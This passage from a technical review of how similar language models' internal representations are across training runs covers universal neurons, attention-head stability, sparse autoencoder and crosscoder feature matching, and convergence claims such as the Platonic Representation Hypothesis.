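| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Starting weights seem to matter more than data order here. Transfer isn't a direct measure of feature similarity, and some occurred even between models with different architectures. Still, the large drop from the first row suggests that even runs with the same hyperparameters differ in ways that affect how one model learns from another.

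### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a small number of families. Some had identifiable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the model's next-token prediction more or less certain.

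Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training in five seeds of GPT-2 Small. For neuron k in one model, they computed

excess correlation = max over ℓ of corr(k, ℓ) − max over r of corr(k, r)

where ℓ runs over the neurons of another model, and r runs over the units of a layer made by randomly mixing that model's neurons. A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best match correlates at 0.8 qualifies if the best match after mixing is only 0.2, but not if it is 0.4. Subtracting the second term removes similarity that would exist even if the individual neurons had no special meaning.

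The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, since a threshold of 0.4 gives 11.33% at the last checkpoint and 0.6 gives 2.41%.

Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all non-universal neurons changed them very little. If the second test zeroed about 94% of the neurons at once, the result is very surprising, and I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

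As with Li and colleagues' unit matching, a low share of matched neurons doesn't mean that the models share few features. This is one reason researchers now often compare features extracted with sparse autoencoders instead.

### Matching attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across many more runs, 1,210 in total. They trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Of these, 24 had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feedforward layers, and used either Adam or AdamW. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations were 12-layer GPT-2 Small models, one trained with Adam and one with AdamW, with 5 runs each on 9 billion tokens.

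They compared attention patterns instead of weights. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. The resulting matrix has a row and a column for each token in the prompt, so its entries mean the same thing in every run. The score for one head in a chosen run, called the anchor, takes four steps:

1. Give the same prompt to the anchor and another run. Flatten the attention matrices of the anchor's head and a head in the same layer of the other run into two long lists, and compute their cosine similarity.
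2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

In symbols, for head i, N runs and P prompts,

Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [ (1/P) · Σₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼ(p)) ]

where n runs over the other runs, j over the heads in the same layer of run n, and A(p) is a head's attention matrix on prompt p. A layer's stability is the average over its heads.

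In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in later layers. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other run raised the stability scores only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from a similar depth.

The score is hard to interpret in absolute terms, because very different heads can get a fairly high score on a short prompt. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another to the first. The first token can attend only to itself, and the token before the second is the first, so the heads agree on the first two rows of the matrix. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts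 grew from 5 to 50 words. This effect may explain part of that drop.

The matching method may also explain part of the dip in the middle layers. It is a form of semi-matching, so a head is easy to match if its layer contains many similar heads. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the least similar to others in the same layer. This could make them harder to match even if each run learned the same set of heads.

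However, there is independent evidence that middle layers are more variable. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models on logical derivations or other symbolic tasks, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The final perplexities were within about 1% of that of a model trained only on the text, but the model that began with logic had noticeably lower CKA with the text-only model in the middle layers. Starting weights can therefore have a lasting effect on those layers, although the starting weights here differed more systematically than those of two random seeds.

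At least some of the disagreement between seeds seems to involve heads that the models use. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the increase in perplexity. The correlations between this increase and stability were small and noisy, but in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to be the more important ones. Other unstable heads may matter little. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found two heads in a small transformer that had almost no effect on its output, and whose weights differed between seeds because nothing in training pushed them to agree.

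### Weight decay and stable heads

Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Limiting the growth of the weights might therefore make runs more alike, so Bali and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW.

AdamW clearly raised head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feedforward layers, and in all the models without them. The gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with feedforward layers. Validation perplexity was nearly the same under both optimizers.

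The Adam runs used no weight decay and the AdamW runs used 0.1, so the comparison is between weight decay and none. It doesn't show whether the way AdamW applies weight decay matters. The 12-layer models also differed in learning rate, which was 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW. The 8-layer results are more reliable because both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.0001 and there were ten times as many runs.

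This roughly fits the theory of linear autoencoders from Shi and colleagues, in which weight decay made runs agree on distances between inputs but left individual directions free to rotate. Attention heads are separate units that can't be rotated into each other as easily, so agreement between heads goes beyond what the theory predicts.

But weight decay might also raise the score without making the heads do more similar things. Smaller query weights produce smaller attention scores, which spread attention more evenly. Suppose one head scores the first of two tokens higher by 2, and another head scores the second higher by 2. The first head's attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, the second's are 0.12 and 0.88, and their cosine similarity is 0.27. Halving the scores changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27 for the first head and the reverse for the second. The similarity rises to 0.65, even though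 the two heads still attend most to different tokens. If this explains the result, weight decay should also make different heads within the same model look more alike, so comparing the two increases would be a useful check.

The larger limitation is that Bali and colleagues compared Adam runs only with other Adam runs, and AdamW runs only with other AdamW runs. They show that weight decay makes runs agree more with each other, but they didn't test whether runs with weight decay learn the same heads as runs without it.

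They also held the learning-rate schedule and warm-up fixed, and left a broader hyperparameter sweep to future work. Comparing Adam runs with AdamW runs would take little compute, because the trained weights are public and no new training would be needed. Each of the 12 matched configurations with 50 runs per optimizer has 2,500 pairs of one Adam run and one AdamW run.

### The residual stream

The residual stream is the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Bali and colleagues used CKA to compare it across runs and found it consistently more stable than the attention heads. The choice of optimizer made little difference. The stream's stability could explain how runs with different heads end up with similar outputs, since different heads can add up to the same total.

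I think this is plausible, but the test is easier for the residual stream, because CKA ignores rotations, whereas the head score requires individual heads to match. The study also used only 100 prompts, which may be too few for a residual stream with 512 or 768 dimensions. If each prompt counted as one input, two unrelated random layers with 512 units would have an uncorrected linear CKA of about 0.84. Bali and colleagues used a nonlinear version of CKA, so this figure doesn't apply exactly, and the bias would be much smaller if they counted every token separately. Either way, a comparison with shuffled prompts would show how much of the similarity is real.

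### Comparisons between settings

Few pretraining studies examine the internals of models trained with different hyperparameters. The language models that Ruan and colleagues trained with Muon differ in effective rank from those they trained with Adam. Zhang and colleagues found that late in training, the profile of singular values changed about a tenth as much per step with Muon as with Adam. Neither result identifies which features the models share.

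He, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled sweep in *Learning to Read Out*. They trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three models differed only in the learning rate of the readout, the matrix that converts the last hidden layer into a score for each token. These models used 0.25, 1 and 4 times the standard rate. The fourth used the standard rate but halved the warm-up from 1,430 to 715 steps.

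He and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary to each model's readout weights at 16 checkpoints, which let them follow individual readout features through training. These features developed earlier with a faster readout. The median feature was strongest at step 128 with the slowest readout, step 64 with the standard one and step 32 with the fastest. Halving the warm-up didn't change this timing at the checkpoints they used.

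The differences in loss were large early on but mostly disappeared. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 2.08 nats lower than the one with the slowest. By the end, all four losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. He and colleagues also found that the slower the readout, the more information the early hidden states contained that didn't yet show up in the model's outputs. Comparing only the outputs of such models partway through training would therefore exaggerate how much their hidden layers differ.

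This is good evidence that the learning rate can affect when features develop, at least in the readout, but much weaker evidence about whether the final features are the same. He and colleagues fitted separate dictionaries to each model and compared when features developed, without matching the features between models. They also trained only one model per setting. The models shared starting weights and data order, which removes two sources of variation but also makes them more likely to resemble each other than independent runs would be.

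## Comparing features extracted with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that a network spreads over many neurons, which makes it an obvious tool for comparing language models trained with different hyperparameters. But the features an SAE learns also depend on its own random seed, and two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can learn mostly different features. A mismatch between the features found in two models may therefore come from the SAEs.

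### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns a layer's activations at one token into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z)

where h is the vector of activations, z the list of feature strengths and ĥ the reconstruction. The function σ keeps the strengths from going negative, R penalizes lists with too much activity, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions, to allow for superposition.

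The standard version uses ReLU for σ and the sum of the strengths, called an L1 penalty, for R. Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8α. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of only 2, for a penalty of 2α, so training favors the single feature. Instead of using this penalty, TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest strengths across a whole batch, averaging k per token, so some tokens can use more features than others.

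### Matching separate SAEs or training a crosscoder

One way to compare two models is to train an SAE on each and match the features. If both SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, one can match features by the cosine similarity between their decoder columns. This doesn't work for separately trained models, because nothing makes the two networks use the same axes. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports that the residual streams of two transformers trained on identical tasks from different seeds differed by what looked like a random rotation.

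*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by matching features on their activations. The method runs both models on the same text and pairs each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate most with its own. This requires the models to split text into the same tokens, and matching rare features takes a lot of text. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens would fire only about 40 times in the 22,500 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for some of their comparisons.

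The other way is to train a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models and gives each feature a single strength, fᵢ, but a separate decoder vector for each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. Its loss for one token is

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

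A feature counts as the same in both models if it fires on the same inputs, whatever its direction in each. To see how much each model has of it, one compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Here are four made-up features in a layer with two dimensions:

| Decoder vector in A | Decoder vector in B | Lengths | Ratio r | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
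| (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 5 and 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 5 and 0 | 1 | undefined |

Based on the ratio, the first two features are fully shared, the third belongs mostly to model A, and the last belongs only to A. The third feature still points in the same direction in both models.

The ratio depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in B were three times as large, a feature that mattered equally in both models would have a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Hyperparameters can easily change that scale, so each model's activations need to be normalized first.

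A long decoder vector also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore replaces the lengths in the ratio with estimated causal effects, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the feature were set to zero. The paper uses subject–verb agreement to compare checkpoints from the same pretraining run, but the ratio would also work for two runs with different learning rates.

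### The same model, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the seed for the starting weights within each pair. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes total similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

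SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42%, even though both were trained on the same data in the same order. The choice of matching rule made little difference. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

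Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, with explanations that accurately predicted when they would fire. One feature, for example, represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. On average, though, features shared by more SAEs were easier to interpret.

Smaller dictionaries are much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE with five seeds, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three larger sizes. The studies use different models and slightly different matching rules, but the trend is clear:

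| Study | Features in the SAE | Matched across SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

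Other training choices also affect which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs that were trained longer or with an L1 penalty, and less between TopK SAEs that kept more features active per token. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, reports that an SAE's training text affected its features more than its seed did.

Two large SAEs fitted to the same copy of Llama 3 8B match on only about 30% of their features. If someone trained two copies at different learning rates, fitted one large SAE to each, and also found a 30% match, the unmatched 70% would not be evidence that the learning rate had changed anything.

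### Shared subspaces beneath unstable features

If a feature fails to reappear in a second SAE, either that SAE doesn't capture the feature's direction or it represents the same region with different features. The second case can arise when activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE could represent them with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each SAE can rebuild every point from at most two of its features. The closest features across the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none match, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

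Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation in June 2026 with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

The average pᵢ was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues called features stable if pᵢ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

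The unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

As a group, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank was 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE also captured the unstable features of another SAE well. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because a random subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions would capture 60% of the variance of unrelated directions on average. Stronger evidence that unstable features tend to lie in the same region comes from a linear classifier trained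 to recognize the unstable features of one SAE by their directions, which did almost as well on another SAE.

This makes the 30% figure less worrying for comparisons between models. If a hyperparameter affected only rare features about fragments of words, it would matter less than the raw match rate suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as a normal one and was more reproducible. But these results concern SAEs trained on a single model, and don't show that the same subspaces would appear in a second pretraining run.

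### More data and better training

Some of the disagreement comes from SAEs that haven't trained for long enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose, and also recorded the weaker condition that the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner, however dissimilar. The results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

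| SAE type | Tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared by the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained when judged by reconstruction, the usual measure, even though almost none of its features are reproducible. Two models compared using such SAEs would look unrelated.

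The agreement in the weaker column may be partly due to the SAEs starting from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, this would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less. The experiment also doesn't show how closely two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would match.

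A shared seed could cause the same problem when researchers compare models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains some of the good matches between SAEs on neighboring layers.

More data would not necessarily bring the match rate to 100%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under several conditions. One is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its features, and the circle example violates this condition. *Aligned Training* (2026) changed the SAE instead, requiring each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have an inner product of 1, which improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B.

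### Predicting which features will reappear

Training dozens of SAEs on every model would take a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single SAE which features would reappear in others. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of k on activations from the middle of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 8,192 features and was trained on a billion tokens. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and they excluded features with a match in only one of them.

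The best single predictor of a feature's stability was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between the feature and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Using how often each feature fires identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, and a classifier using six statistics, including these two, does so 87% of the time.

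Lim and colleagues had expected less agreement in crowded regions, since crowding would seem to leave more freedom in choosing directions, as on the circle. Crowded features might match more easily just because there are more directions nearby, so the researchers compared when the matched features fired. The median correlation was 0.90, while the second-best match had almost none. Agreement was also highest among the most crowded features, so the matches seem to be real.

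A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and somewhat less well on GPT-2. This could reduce the compute needed to compare language models, since researchers could compare only the features that are likely to be stable. However, all the SAEs for a given model saw their data in the same order, which probably makes them easier to match.

The share of stable features depended strongly on k, the number of active features per token. It was 64.2% at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256, where most features rarely fired. Comparing two language models therefore requires SAEs with the same settings. Even then, the comparison may not be entirely fair, because a value of k that suits a model trained with one weight decay might be too high for a model trained with another.

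### Feature spaces in different language models

Lan and colleagues asked whether SAE features are arranged the same way in different models. After pairing features by their activations, they dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top tokens in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis, using matrices in which each row is a feature rather than an input.

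The SVCCA similarity between paired features from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. A stricter measure, the correlation between distances among features in one model and distances among their counterparts in the other, was only 0.195, though this was also far above chance. The two models therefore seem to arrange their paired features similarly up to a linear map, but they are much less similar in which features are close together.

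Groups of related features often scored well too. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions and 0.72 for 32 features about countries, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for random pairings. In a comparison of two generations of Gemma, the countries group did not score significantly above chance.

These scores cover only the pairs that remained after filtering, usually about 20% of them and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Scoring higher than random pairings is also weak evidence of similarity. The Pythia comparison is the most relevant to hyperparameters, because the two models come from the same family and differ mainly in width and depth. A baseline from two Pythia-70M models with different seeds would make it much more informative.

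In *Towards Universality* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues used SAE features to compare more distant architectures, transformers and Mambas. Lindsey and colleagues instead trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. When they grouped features by where each feature's decoder vector was longest, one group covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The middle layers split into one group for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that the larger models learn some features that the smallest lacks, but Lindsey and colleagues describe the analysis as very preliminary.

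### What a crosscoder gets wrong

A crosscoder's loss can make shared features look exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this happens. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength b in model B and the crosscoder gives it a decoder vector of length w. When the feature fires with fᵢ = 1, the cost in B is

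(b − w)² + λw

which is smallest at w = b − λ/2, or at w = 0 if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 in A and 0.15 in B gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature exists in both models, but its ratio says that it belongs only to A.

The second problem is that the L1 penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features that always fire together, so it doesn't encourage sharing. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not. BatchTopK largely fixed both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, and it limits the number of active features, so two features use more of that budget than one.

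Crosscoders are also biased toward shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. If a feature removes 3 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty for each model it appears in, a shared feature lowers the total loss by 4 and an exclusive one lowers it by 2. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, the crosscoder therefore learns shared features before exclusive ones.

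### Crosscoders on separately trained models

Most crosscoder studies compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, came closer to comparing hyperparameters. They trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They compared an ordinary dense model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feedforward networks. Both models used the same number of parameters per token.

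A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared, although their decoder vectors in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard objective overestimates how much the models share. This may well be true, given the bias toward shared features, but the cosine similarities are poor evidence for it. Separately trained models have different axes, so even a perfectly shared feature would usually point in unrelated directions in the two models. In a layer with 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.04.

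Their best crosscoder combined BatchTopK with a set of features that had to use the same decoder vector in both models. It explained about 87% of the variance and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 for the dense model only and 910 for the mixture of experts only. These counts depend on a loose definition of "only", however. They used a different norm ratio,

Δ = ½ · (1 + (a − b) / max(a, b))

where a and b are the lengths in the dense model and the mixture of experts, and they classified a feature as dense-only if Δ was above 0.7. At that cutoff, b can be as much as 60% of a. Minder and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.9 for the same ratio, which allows only 20%.

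*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias toward shared features more directly. Its crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features, and A's exclusive features can't be used to reconstruct B's activations. On synthetic data with 102 exclusive features among 2,048, it found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

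They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. One difference they found was a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese government's narratives, and strengthening it made the model's answers resemble propaganda. To test whether the shared part of the dictionary connected the models, they translated a direction for sycophancy from Llama into Qwen. It made Qwen sycophantic too, so the crosscoder can match at least some directions across different architectures.

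This crosscoder method is good for finding particular differences but unsuitable for measuring how much two models share. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model's exclusive features. Training would probably fill that space with features even if the two models differed only in seed. They report that most of these features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. The results also varied with the crosscoder's own seed. The Qwen feature appeared in all three runs with the 5% division, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two.

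A baseline from models that differ only in seed would help with all these biases. For a crosscoder, this baseline is the number of features that seem exclusive to one of two such models.

### A test for two settings

To compare two learning rates properly with SAEs, a researcher would need several pretraining runs at each rate and several SAEs on each run. With five runs per rate and five SAEs per run, there are 50 SAEs, which form three kinds of pairs. The match rates here are invented:

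| Pair of SAEs | Number of pairs | What differs | Example match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run | 100 | SAE seed | 60% |
| Same learning rate, different runs | 500 | SAE seed and run seed | 50% |
| Different learning rates | 625 | SAE seed, run seed and learning rate | 44% |

In this example, 56% of features fail to match across learning rates. Differences between SAEs alone account for 40 percentage points of that, changing the language model's seed adds another 10, and changing the learning rate adds only 6. All three mismatch rates have to be measured by comparing feature activations, because decoder directions are comparable only within a single language model training run. A significance test should reassign whole training runs to the two learning rates rather than individual SAEs.

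The reappearance measure of Gerasimov and colleagues could identify which features differ. Suppose a feature from one SAE appears in all 4 of the other SAEs on its run, in 18 of the 20 on other runs at the same learning rate, and in 2 of the 25 at the other rate. That feature probably depends on the learning rate. If it appeared in all 4 on its own run but in few of those on other runs at either rate, it would depend on the language model's seed. If it appeared in none of the 4, the most likely explanation would be the SAE's seed.

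No published study seems to have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare networks trained on the same data with different hyperparameters. The closest is *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAEs on language models before and after pruning, the removal of some of their weights. As a baseline, it also compares SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched under its strict rule. In one Llama model, removing half the weights lowered this match rate from 2.3% to 1.1%. Changing hyperparameters could have a similar effect, so each setting needs its own SAE baseline. But a pruned model is a modified copy of the original, so the study doesn't address differences between pretraining runs.

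The language models for a full test already exist. The PolyPythias runs could be used to test width and depth together, and the runs from Bali and colleagues could be used to test weight decay, so only the SAEs would need to be trained.

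## Comparisons of released models that differ in many ways at once

Released models are already trained, so researchers can compare far larger and more varied networks than any controlled sweep could cover. But two released models usually differ in data, size, architecture and hyperparameters at once. The best-known claim from such comparisons is that capable models are growing more alike, and in 2026 several groups disagreed about how far this is true.

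### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and even types of input are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the events behind them.

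The theoretical argument uses an idealized network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. At its optimum, the inner product of their representations is, up to a constant,

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, this is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, the probabilities would be the same for both, so a picture model and a text model would learn the same inner products. Real pictures have many possible captions, so the argument holds only roughly.

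The paper gives three reasons why real networks might approach this endpoint. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. Weight decay might strengthen that preference and so help cause convergence, but the paper reports no test of this.

The evidence comes mostly from nearest-neighbor overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of tasks agreed with each other more than the weak ones did. A second comparison gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbors with the vision models, though the overlap never rose above 0.16.

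### What calibration did to the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the second comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs, which was enough to inflate raw CKA. They therefore calibrated each score against shuffled inputs and checked how well it still tracked the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
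|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. After calibrating the scores, they found no agreement on exact distances, even among nearby inputs.

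### Larger evaluation sets

With only 1,024 inputs, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives the example of a photograph of a car. Both models might choose the only other car in a small set, but in a large set the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

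The measurements fit this account. With ten neighbors per input, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 on 1,024 inputs to 0.008 on 15 million. When the number of neighbors was always 1% of the set, the overlap stayed about the same. The original study's ten neighbors were also about 1% of its inputs, as were the neighbors in the main setting used by Gröger and colleagues, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration is fairly coarse.

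The trend with capability also depends on the number of neighbors. On a million inputs, it disappeared with ten neighbors and came back with 10,000. *Back into Plato's Cave* also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 inputs, and they did not continue the trend when capability was measured by a reasoning or knowledge benchmark.

### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. Two models agree on this global measure if their trees contain the same links, even if the links differ in length.

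Tree overlap rose with model size even after calibration. The paper then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight of

exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three values the neighbor score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted level, and the tree score did much the same. Some drop is unavoidable, because the weights can only lower a score. The better evidence is that the increase with model size also flattened as τ shrank. The paper concludes that models converge on relations between inputs, both local and global, much more than on distances.

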